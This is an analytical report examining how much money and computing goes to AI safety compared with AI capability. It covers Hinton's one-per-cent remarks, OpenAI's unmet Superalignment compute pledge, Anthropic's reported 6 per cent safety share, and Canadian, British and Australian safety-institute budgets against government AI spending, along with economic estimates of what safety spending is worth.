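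The Centre for Effective Altruism put AI safety spending at about $6.6 million in 2016 and forecast about $10.5 million for 2017. A hundred times those amounts would be about $660 million and $1.05 billion. Whether that is a sensible total for AI research in 2017 depends on what counts as AI research, which forum users also disagreed about. Another contributor, who built AI systems professionally, thought the ratio was more like a thousand to one if machine-learning development counted. With the centre's figures, that would be $6.6 billion to $10.5 billion.

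The 100 to 1 ratio was a guess. The contributor argued that it would be weird to put so little of a project's effort into making sure the project does what it should, and that argument would have been just as good at 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

### Hinton's one in a hundred

Hinton was using the same proportion by 2023, when he spoke at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. According to *Godfather of AI*, an article by the conference's organiser, Web Summit, he said that "99 very smart people" were trying to make AI better and "one very smart person" was working out how to stop it from taking over. He was speaking figuratively. *State of AI Report 2022* had already counted about 300 safety researchers at the large labs alone.

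The University of Toronto article also uses the figures 99 and 1 per cent, this time as shares of corporate investment. A company could have 1 per cent of its researchers on safety and spend 0.1 per cent of its money there, so it would be surprising if both splits were exactly 99 to 1. It is more likely that Hinton uses the same figures to describe the imbalance whether he is discussing researchers or money.

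Hinton was more careful on 26 February 2026, when he testified to a Canadian Senate committee studying the effects of AI. A senator asked how a government could encourage "maternal instincts" in AI, his idea for making powerful systems care about people. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he replied that nobody knows how to solve the existential threat and that there is hardly any research on it. "Maybe 1% of AI researchers are working on it, maybe less," he said. He gave no source for the figure, and no senator asked for one.

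This version clearly counts people and uses a narrow idea of safety. Hinton was talking about research into living with AI that is more intelligent than humans. Elsewhere in the session he called for rigorous testing of chatbots, for example to find out whether they encourage children to kill themselves, but he treated that as a separate and more tractable job. He also said that bias worried him less. The Emerging Technology Observatory's 2 per cent includes a good deal of research on both.

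He told the senators that many of his former students work at the forefront of the industry and that he learns about it by talking to them. Those conversations could give him a fair impression of what researchers work on, but much less information about budgets.

Eight weeks later he made his "maybe one percent" remark to the Geneva conference, which a United Nations research institute had helped to organise. In AFP's report, carried by the Black Belt News Network (2026), the remark follows his warning that humans urgently need to find out whether they can coexist with superintelligent AI. If he was still talking about coexistence, he was repeating his Senate claim, and AFP's paraphrase, "making it safer", is broader than what he meant. A recording of the talk would show what he was referring to.

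A later retelling makes the guess read more like a statistic. *Hinton Warns*, an article from DataFunTalk, a publisher that covers big data and AI, reports that "only about 1% of AI R&D" goes to "making sure this thing doesn't go wrong". AFP's report has neither phrase. The article also omits the word "maybe", and because "R&D" (research and development) usually refers to a budget, a reader would think of money.

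DataFunTalk also applies the 1 per cent to UNCTAD's $4.8 trillion market forecast, and reports Hinton as saying that almost all of "this investment" goes on bigger models and more computing. The forecast is for sales in 2033, and there is no sign that Hinton mentioned it. DataFunTalk probably took the connection from the United Nations' own news story, in which Okic covered both the forecast and Hinton's talk. Both articles compare the future market with the size of Japan's economy. DataFunTalk also credits UNCTAD officials with a warning about a "second great split" between countries, which closely resembles a remark that Okic attributes to the head of the International Telecommunication Union. DataFunTalk's page is poor evidence of what Hinton said, because it is probably second-hand and carries a notice that it was distilled from other material.

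| Use | Wording | Share of what | What counts as safety | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum contributor, 2017 | "something like 100 times as much funding" | Research funding | Undefined | Guess |
| Hinton at Collision, 2023 | "99 very smart people" against one | People | Stopping AI from taking over | Figure of speech |
| Hinton, in the University of Toronto article | 99 per cent against one per cent | Corporate investment | Undefined | Figure of speech that sounds like a measurement |
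| Hinton at the Canadian Senate, February 2026 | "Maybe 1% of AI researchers" | People | Research on the existential threat | Guess |
| Hinton in Geneva, April 2026 | "maybe one percent" | Work on AI, in AFP's paraphrase | Making AI safer, in AFP's paraphrase | Guess |
| DataFunTalk, on the Geneva talk | "only about 1% of AI R&D" | Research and development | Preventing things from going wrong | Guess presented as a statistic |

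The claim is wrong if the 1 per cent is a share of data-centre spending. Hinton told the senators that the big technology companies together are investing about a trillion dollars in data centres. One per cent of that is about $10 billion, far above any published count of safety spending. Even 1 per cent of the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 is $7.25 billion, about four times what the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects donors to give that year.

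### What it would take to check

Testing the Senate version would require a list of AI researchers and a rule for deciding which of them work on the existential threat. Papers are a rough substitute. In the count of machine-learning conference papers, 8.3 per cent of the 2026 papers were in the safety class. Hinton would be right about conference papers if roughly one in eight of those safety papers dealt with the threat he has in mind. That is quite possible, since the class includes a lot of general work on how models function internally. But the compilers didn't score the papers for this, so the count neither confirms nor refutes his guess.

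The investment version can only be tested with information from inside the companies. Data on staff costs would help, but data on computing matters more, because the amount available varies so much between researchers. Hinton told the senators that one of his students could have 100 specialised chips to himself at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, but left to work for Elon Musk, where he could get 100,000. A headcount would not reflect this increase in the computing available to him.

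A company that wanted to publish a safety share would also have to decide whether to count the cost of monitoring models that customers use, and whether to divide by its research computing or by all of its computing.

AI companies have mostly not disclosed what share of their resources goes to safety. After interviewing Hinton in 2025, CBS News asked the AI labs mentioned in its report what share of their computing goes to safety research. The report, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, mentions Google, xAI and OpenAI. All the labs said safety was important, but none gave a number. Hinton thought the share should be "like a third". A lab that gives no number may not be spending little, because how it divides its chips would be useful to competitors, and it may not have sorted its projects into safety and capability at all. But Hinton's figure of 1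 per cent of corporate investment couldn't have come from anything these companies told CBS.

Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did warn investors that the returns on this spending are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited chips, money and skilled people.

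### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI made the only public promise that outsiders could, in principle, have checked against a number. In July 2023 it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. Kahn (2024) quotes the commitment in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

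People often shorten OpenAI's pledge to "20 per cent of its computing power", which is a much bigger promise. The pledge was for 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. The wording also leaves the timing open. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the rest in the fourth.

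The difference is large for a company whose computing is growing quickly. The table below uses invented numbers for a company that had secured 100 units of computing by the time of the pledge, uses all 100 in the first year, and doubles its computing every year. Doubling is a reasonable assumption for this industry. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to figures The Indian Express took from Anthropic's public filing.

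| Year | Total computing | Pledge read as 5 units a year | Share | Pledge read as 20 units a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 20 | 10% |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 1.3% | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | 20 | 2.5% |
| All four | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 80 | 5.3% |

On the less generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team only about 1 per cent of its computing power over the four years.

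Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its computing came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

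The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and people who have lost an internal argument about resources may not describe it neutrally. Still, they agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, supported it publicly. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted as a board member to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

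OpenAI disbanded the team within days of Leike's resignation, less than eleven months into the four years, and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. The team had done some research by then, including a paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

A figure for the shortfall came later, in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an 18-month investigation by The New Yorker and puts the team's share at only 1 to 2 per cent of computing. The blogger thezvi quotes long passages from that investigation in *OpenAI #16* and credits them to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources described, but daily.dev's summary is second-hand and does not make clear whether the base is the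 computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or all the computing it had when the team was at work. Those amounts could be very different because the company was growing fast.

The 1 to 2 per cent is close to Hinton's figure, but it covers only one team. It leaves out the computing used by OpenAI's other safety staff, so the company's safety share was higher. On the loosest reading that Kahn's source mentioned, the team would get a little computing for three years and the bulk in the fourth, so 1 or 2 per cent in the first year could still have been on schedule. OpenAI then closed the team, which ruled out catching up in the fourth year. The evidence that OpenAI failed to deliver is therefore strong, but the promise was so loosely worded that it is unclear exactly how much computing OpenAI had committed.

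### Anthropic's week in July

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. This is one of three measures meant to let outsiders follow AI development inside the leading companies. The other two, described in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, are how much of the research AI does and how well the company oversees its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

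*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, by Soni for Reuters, reported that about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, and that the share was 12 per cent for research done by AI itself. Those shares correspond to capability-to-safety ratios of about 16 to 1 and 7 to 1. The company called the figures conservative because, when computing advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that computing as capability work.

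That rule could lower the safety share a great deal. Suppose another 10 per cent of the research computing served safety and capabilities equally. The safety share would be 6 per cent under Anthropic's rule, 11 per cent if that computing were split evenly, and 16 per cent if all of it counted as safety.

The safety share also depends on which week is measured. A company may devote a large part of its chips to one training run for weeks and then stop. If it uses 100 units of computing for research, 6 of them for safety, and a 40-unit training run ends, the safety share rises to 10 per cent without any new safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the period as 13 to 20 July, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that week was typical.

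Journalists have already begun to change the numbers. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave the range as "between 6 to 12%" and the purpose as "safety monitoring". Anthropic measures oversight of its agents separately, so "monitoring" is probably too narrow. EconoTimes read the 12 per cent as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven research, in which case it would not be a safety share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and The Indian Express agree with Reuters that it is safety's share of AI-driven research, which is the more likely reading.

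On the Reuters reading, the safety share was 12 per cent for AI-driven research and 6 per cent for all research. AI-driven research would then have used at most half of the research computing, because otherwise its safety work alone would push the total safety share above 6 per cent. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining research would be 4 per cent.

Anthropic's 6 per cent is the closest thing to a measurement of the 1 per cent claim, and it is six times as high. It doesn't refute Hinton. He was describing AI researchers everywhere, most of whom don't work for a company that promotes itself as focused on safety, and in the Senate he meant only research on the existential threat. But anyone who applies the 1 per cent to Anthropic's research computing has to explain why the company's own estimate is wrong. It could be wrong because Anthropic classified its own research and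 has an obvious interest in a respectable number, particularly a few weeks before offering its shares to the public.

Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's spending on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026 at a minimum of $5.93 billion. A 6 per cent share of that would be about $356 million, more than twice Air Street's $133 million for the whole of 2025. This estimate extrapolates from one week to half a year, and some of the company's own use of Claude is not research. Halving it to allow for that still leaves $178 million.

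A share of computing can also understate the effort that goes into safety. According to Business Today, Anthropic noted that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. Its 6 per cent share of computing therefore can't go into the same series as the 3.4 per cent share of headcount from Parmy Olson's column.

### OpenAI's other 20 per cent

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on 19 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and put the extra computing for its new safety monitoring at about 20 per cent. This figure is separate from the 20 per cent of computing that OpenAI promised for safety in 2023.

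The pledge was for research into controlling future AI, while the overhead is the computing used to monitor systems at work. The overhead is also added to other computing, so 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work make up 16.7 per cent of the combined total. Calculating the share for the whole company requires knowing how much of its computing is monitored. If half is, for example, monitoring would add 10 units to every 100 units of other computing, or about 9 per cent of the total.

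This monitoring would not count towards the safety share under the motive test, because a company whose agents might break into other people's computers has commercial and legal reasons to watch them. It would count under the effect test, and any company with this kind of overhead would then have a much higher share than Hinton's figure.

General searches found no comparable figure from Google or Meta for 2025 or 2026. Nobody checked each company's own reports, so one may exist.

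### Could outsiders verify a safety share?

Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor measures such as these. That would improve on self-reporting, but the evaluators would need records to inspect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for keeping them. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used and details such as the type of chip, the model and who ran the job. It would then classify the jobs and publish the totals. In the paper's illustration, monitoring is a separate type of job from research and answering customers, so a figure like OpenAI's overhead could not be counted in the research total unnoticed.

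Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it separates capability work from everything else, including serving customers. In one of their examples, a company that is slowing down spends 20 per cent of its computing on capability research and 51 per cent on customers. The 80 per cent that does not go to capability research therefore cannot be counted as safety work.

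They also think that companies would try to cheat. They judge the basic version of their system too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even against a company working hard to mislead the auditors. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, because in their examples capability research falls from 66 per cent of computing to 20. If the 6 per cent means 6 per cent of a company's total computing, though, auditors could not tell a company that uses 1 per cent of its computing for safety from one that uses 6.

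## Ratios of government money alone

Tristan Harris's 2,000 to 1, like most of the ratios in circulation, compares companies' money with donors' money. Both sides include little government money, so a government could change its own AI budget greatly without changing the ratio much. Canada gives its AI safety institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million. If capability gets US$310 billion and safety gets the US$155 million that Harris cited, adding Canada's money to the safety side would lower the ratio only to about 1,900 to 1.

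Legislators have control mainly over public money, so a more useful ratio for them compares government spending on AI safety with the government's other AI spending. Neither Stuart Russell's testimony to US senators nor Geoffrey Hinton's to Canadian senators gives such a ratio.

The ratio depends heavily on what the institute's funding is compared with. The Canadian AI sector attracted more than C$8.6 billion of venture capital in 2022, which is 860 times the institute's yearly budget. The ratio of the government's own AI package to the institute's funding is about 47 to 1.

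### Canada

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced C$2.4 billion for AI in April 2024. The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) itemised the package, so the Canadian ratio is unusually easy to check. The package included C$2 billion for computing power for researchers and companies, C$200 million for start-ups and the use of AI in sectors such as farming and health care, C$100 million to help smaller businesses build and use AI, and C$50 million to retrain workers whose jobs AI might disrupt. The safety institute got C$50 million, and C$5.1 million was for a commissioner to enforce an AI bill that Parliament never passed.

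The items total C$2,405.1 million, so the institute's share is 2.1 per cent. The table gives the share under other definitions.

| What counts as safety | Safety figure | Compared with | Ratio | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | C$50 million | Rest of the package | 47 to 1 | 2.1% |
| The institute | C$50 million | Computing only | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |
| The institute's investigator-led research | C$27 million | Rest of the package | 88 to 1 | 1.1% |
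| The institute and the commissioner | C$55.1 million | Rest of the package | 43 to 1 | 2.3% |
| The institute, the commissioner and retraining | C$105.1 million | Rest of the package | 22 to 1 | 4.4% |

The 40 to 1 ratio is the closest to a true capability-to-safety ratio, because helping a farm to use AI doesn't make AI more capable. It is still approximate, since safety researchers can use public computing too. The last row follows Harris's broad 2025 definition, which counted money for "defending society". The C$27 million in the third row, the smallest safety figure in the table, is a federal contribution to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs part of the institute's work. Even this figure isn't confined to the risk of AI escaping human control, since it covers subjects such as privacy and the detection of AI-generated content.

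All of these ratios assume that the money is spent over the same years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) confirms that the institute's C$50 million is for five years and is part of the C$2.4 billion package. The April announcement gave no period for the package as a whole. If the government spent the rest of the package in three years, that would be about C$785 million a year against the institute's C$10 million, a ratio of 79 to 1 for those years.

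Comparing only research money gives a smaller ratio. Canada's three federal research councils awarded C$936.8 million for AI research over seven years starting in 2017–18, or about C$134 million a year. If CIFAR spends its C$27 million for safety research over five years, or C$5.4 million a year, the ratio is about 25 to 1. The two figures cover different years, and some of the councils' grants probably paid for safety research, which would lower the ratio further.

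In June 2026 Canada launched a new national AI strategy. *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) reported another C$50 million for the safety institute, which is 2.2 per cent of the headline total. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the institute's ability to test AI models. But *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) names safety as a priority without giving any amounts, so the figure for the second C$50 million comes from press reports.

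The total is uncertain too. *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 budget by the law firm Gowling WLG, puts the strategy's initial investment at C$2.7 billion, which would lower the safety share to 1.9 per cent. It also lists two Canadian government investments that affect the ratio more than the size of the strategy does: C$150 million in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio to develop safe AI, and up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

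If neither investment comes out of the strategy's own money, adding LawZero to both the safety figure and the total raises safety's share from 1.9 to 7 per cent. Adding Cohere to the total then lowers it to 4.5 per cent. LawZero builds AI systems as well as studying their risks, and counting it as capability work instead would lower the share to about 1 per cent of the same total.

Some government support for AI doesn't appear as spending. The November budget promises Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of computing power, and the government plans to attract private investors by sharing their risk and committing to buy capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of US$38 billion a gigawatt, data centres of that size would cost about US$19 billion. The cost to taxpayers could be far lower, depending on how often the government has to pay out under these arrangements. BetaKit's *What's in Budget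 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) lists no new money for the safety institute among the budget's AI measures, although the government is considering a Technology Stability Board to assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control.

### The United Kingdom

On 3 February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was spending "£2 billion on supporting all AI-related projects", but did not say over what period. The minister was answering a peer who wanted the government to produce its own long-range forecast of AI's effects. The exchange is in Westminster Brief (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

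The obvious safety figure is the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. *AI on a budget*, an article by Dudley-Nicholson for the Australian news agency AAP, gives it as $120 million without naming the currency. That is roughly £60 million if these are Australian dollars. The ratios below are rough because the figure comes from press reporting rather than a British budget document.

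Dividing £2 billion by £60 million gives 33, but the £2 billion may cover several years. The next table spreads it over different periods, on the assumption that it includes the institute, as "all AI-related projects" suggests.

| Period covered by the £2 billion | AI spending per year | Other AI spending to the institute's budget | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £2 billion | 32 to 1 | 3% |
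| Three years | £667 million | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Four years | £500 million | 7 to 1 | 12% |
| Five years | £400 million | 6 to 1 | 15% |

The £2 billion seems more likely to cover several years than one, but the minister's answer doesn't make this clear. If AAP meant US dollars, every share in the table would be about 50% larger.

The institute's whole budget also overstates spending on narrowly defined safety research. Its Alignment Project, which will fund research on keeping advanced AI controllable, has up to £15 million to give out. That is at most 0.75 per cent of £2 billion, if both sums cover the same period. But the institute isn't the only public body working on safety. The government also has a fund for companies that check whether AI products are safe, and regulators such as Ofcom, which enforces online safety law, deal with chatbots.

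It is also unclear what "all AI-related projects" includes. Baroness Kidron told peers in January that the Ministry of Defence had just awarded the American company Palantir a £240 million contract to support operational decisions. That is about four times the institute's annual budget. If such contracts are not included in the £2 billion, total public spending on AI is higher and the safety share is lower.

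### Australia and the United States

Australia has a figure for government spending on AI safety but no matching total for government AI spending. When the industry minister announced the country's AI Safety Institute in November 2025, he declined to give its budget before the mid-year budget update, but promised that it would be "funded to do its job properly" (Ayres 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Dudley-Nicholson later reported A$29.9 million over four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, with A$3.5 million for the financial year then under way.

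For the institute to have the same 2.1 per cent share as Canada's 2024 package, the Australian government's AI spending would have to be about A$1.4 billion over the same four years. Comparing a reliable total with that figure would show whether Australia's share is higher or lower.

Campaigners have also compared AI safety funding with the whole government budget. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article on the Australian public-policy website Pearls and Irritations, asks for up to A$100 million a year and calls this a rounding error in a federal budget of A$735 billion. The institute's current average annual funding is about 0.001 per cent of that budget. Both figures are public money, but most of the budget goes to pensions, health care, defence and other things unrelated to AI, so almost any small agency would look neglected by this measure.

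Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), by an Australian charity that campaigned for an institute, compared the institute's cost with the expected benefits of AI. It proposed spending A$8 million to A$50 million a year, which it put at 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the yearly economic value that faster adoption could bring by 2030. The range is wide mostly because forecasts of that value run from A$45 billion to A$600 billion. These percentages resemble Harris's 0.05 per cent, but they are shares of forecast income, not of spending.

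None of the campaign documents or debates discussed below contains a ratio of public AI spending to public safety spending for the United States. Good Ancestors comes closest when it lists the US$500 billion Stargate project and Britain's £100 million safety institute as examples of what "leading nations" are committing. Their ratio would be thousands to one, but it would compare mostly private American money with public British money, so it would not describe either government's budget.

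### What legislators have said

British MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber. No speaker gave a ratio of capability spending to safety spending, according to the full record in Parallel Parliament (2025), another site that republishes debates. Iqbal Mohamed opened the debate, thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare, and urged MPs to read the group's briefing. He cited many other figures, including an estimate that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health emergency. He also quoted Hinton and Russell on the danger of losing control of AI, but no one mentioned Hinton's 1 per cent or the 2,000 to 1 ratio that Harris credits to Russell.

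Most speakers wanted legislation and few asked for money, which may explain the absence of a spending ratio, since a ratio is mainly useful to someone asking for money. Chris Evans made the clearest request for extra public funding, for writing programmes threatened by AI-generated novels. Mohamed came closest to an argument about the AI budget in his closing speech, when he complained that foreign technology companies take British subsidies and tax reliefs and move their profits abroad. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned almost £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, but gave no amount for the AI Security Institute.

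The House of Lords debated the control of advanced AI on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, had help from ControlAI, another campaign group, and Baroness Ritchie thanked the group for its briefings. Again, no one used a spending ratio (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Goldsmith did cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. That figure is about knowledge, but someone summarising the debate in a hurry could easily mistake it for safety's share of spending.

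Lord Leong, answering for the government, gave figures of £15 million for the Alignment Project and about £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit in the same speech. Dividing the second by the first gives about 33 to 1, though no peer did so. The ratio needs care because he gave no period for either sum and the project isn't the government's only spending on safety.

The February exchange that produced the £2 billion figure contains no ratio either, though a peer said that the head of the International Monetary Fund had warned at Davos that AI was moving fast and nobody knew how to make it safe. Peers also debated AI on 29 January 2026, and someone may have used a ratio then.

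An Australian Senate committee examined AI during 2024. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, attached to the committee's report, Pocock (2024) asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in its next budget. He gave no amount or ratio, though a witness at one of the committee's hearings may have quoted a ratio. He cited testimony from Greg Sadler, head of Good Ancestors, who said that Australia's National AI Centre exists to promote the use of AI and so has a "competing requirement" with safety. Sadler wanted a separate institute on the British model.

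### Comparing institutes with each other

Once Australia had promised an institute, Pocock asked at a later Senate hearing why it would get so much less money than the British and Canadian ones. This comparison avoids most of the problems with capability-to-safety ratios, because all the money is public, the institutes do similar work, and nobody has to decide whether a data centre counts as capability spending.

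Differences in period and currency can still mislead. Dudley-Nicholson put Britain's $120 million a year next to Canada's $50 million over five years, which could suggest that the Canadian institute has nearly half as much as the British one, when it has about a twelfth as much per year. The comparison also changes when the amounts are divided by population, as in the last column of this table, which uses rough totals of 69 million people for the UK, 41 million for Canada and 28 million for Australia.

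| Institute | Reported money | Average per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Probably A$120 million a year | A$120 million | About A$1.75 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | About A$0.25 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million | About A$0.25 |

The *Pearls and Irritations* article puts the British institute's funding at 16 times that of Australia's, which matches the yearly averages. Per person, the British institute gets between six and seven times as much, and Australia's funding is level with Canada's original budget. Canada would move ahead if the extra C$50 million reported in 2026 covers a similar period. Total budgets are arguably the better measure, because testing a new model costs the same whatever the size of the country. But a politician accused of letting Australia trail Canada could fairly cite the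 per-person figures.

The *Pearls and Irritations* article also makes a different case for spending more, which is that a larger institute would earn Australia early access to new models, influence over international standards and a share of the business of testing AI. The article says Britain was able to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of its institute's funding. Funding probably helped, but Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, started its institute early and has signed agreements with AI companies, including Anthropic. Australia might spend A$100 million a year, about twice as much per person as Britain, and still get access later than Britain does.

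A minister can answer a comparison between institutes in ways that wouldn't work against a ratio based on AI spending. Asked about money, Ayres told the hearing that Australia was setting up its institute much as Britain and Canada had, inside a government department, and that all of them would get "stronger and better over time". His position is easier to defend because the A$7.5 million average is only just below A$8 million, the bottom of the range Good Ancestors proposed in January 2025.

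In Britain the same comparison is a reason for satisfaction. Lord Colgrain told peers that the institute had more researchers than any other in the world, and Narayan called it "uniquely the best in the world" at work such as understanding security risks. But a safety institute can rank first whether it receives a large or a small share of its country's AI budget. Unlike Australian campaigners, who can point to Britain, British campaigners who want more money for safety therefore have to compare it with AI spending.

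## Whether a low ratio shows that too little is spent

Most people who quote a capability-to-safety ratio do so to argue for spending more on safety. Geoffrey Hinton's Geneva talk is typical. According to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), he contrasted the danger of superintelligent AI with the "maybe one percent" he said goes to safety, and added, "It's crazy."

The argument is missing a premise, because Hinton gave a large risk and a small share in that talk but no figure for what the share should be. One per cent is too little only if the right share is higher. The ratio can't show whether it is, because both of its numbers measure current spending.

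The same numbers can look reassuring. Semafor's writer described the view of effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development, that 30,000 safety papers is a lot for such a young technology. He asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers could learn from early crashes and improve the next car, while Hinton fears a failure that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

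### The one-third targets

According to Fortune (2023), Hinton also tweeted in May 2023 that AI development should continue, but with "comparable resources" going into making it safe. That implies a ratio of about 1 to 1.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) set the best-known target, asking companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The first version appeared in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

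The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reported that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. Spending a third of the budget on safety gives a capability-to-safety ratio of 2 to 1 if the rest goes to capability work. But they call a third "comparable to" capability funding. The two amounts would be equal if another third went to capability work and the rest to something else, such as product development.

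Their reasons support spending more on safety, but they would support a fifth or a half as well as a third. They write that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, that bigger models won't solve safety problems by themselves, and that so few people have worked on many of these problems that more research may well make progress. They introduce the figure of a third with the words "Given the stakes". They also admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

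Hinton's later targets are shares of computing. In a 2024 BNN Bloomberg interview, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, he wanted companies to spend 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control. He thought it wise to run many experiments while AI is still slightly less intelligent than people. He doubted that any company would do this alone, but thought they might not object if all of them had to. In 2025 he told CBS News that the share should be "like a third".

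| Target | Share of what | Ratio, if the rest is all capability |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023: "comparable resources" | Resources in general | About 1 to 1 |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023: at least a third | AI research and development budgets | At most 2 to 1 |
| Hinton, 2024: 20 to 30 per cent | Computing | 4 to 1 to 2.3 to 1 |
| Hinton, 2025: "like a third" | Computing | About 2 to 1 |

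A third of computing and a third of research can be very different amounts. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, a third of all computing and infrastructure costs would be about $3 billion, while a third of spending on training, research and its own use of Claude would be about $2 billion.

In autumn 2026 Hinton proposed a rule that needs no target share for safety spending. According to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, he wants companies to convince a regulator that an AI system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, which he said takes "about a billion dollars worth of work". A company would then spend whatever the proof cost, which might be a small share of Anthropic's budget but enough to ruin a start-up.

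### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much Americans should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He assumed that they care only about their own lives. The answer depends on the value of a life, the size of the risk and how much the spending reduces it.

Economists measure the value of a life by what people pay for small reductions in their chance of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a value of about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so this value equals about 180 years of consumption.

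Jones assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade or two, which is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. In one survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year.

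People should pay that much only if the money removes the whole risk, so Jones also needs a number for effectiveness. He supposes that if everyone spends 1 per cent more on safety, the risk falls by at least 0.01 per cent of itself, for example from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. At the best level of spending:

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

= 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

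Jones's lower bound is 1.8 per cent of GDP, or about $560 billion a year for the United States. It is a lower bound only for someone who accepts all three numbers behind it, and halving any of them halves the result.

In his full model, returns diminish as spending grows. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable half, lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

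| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
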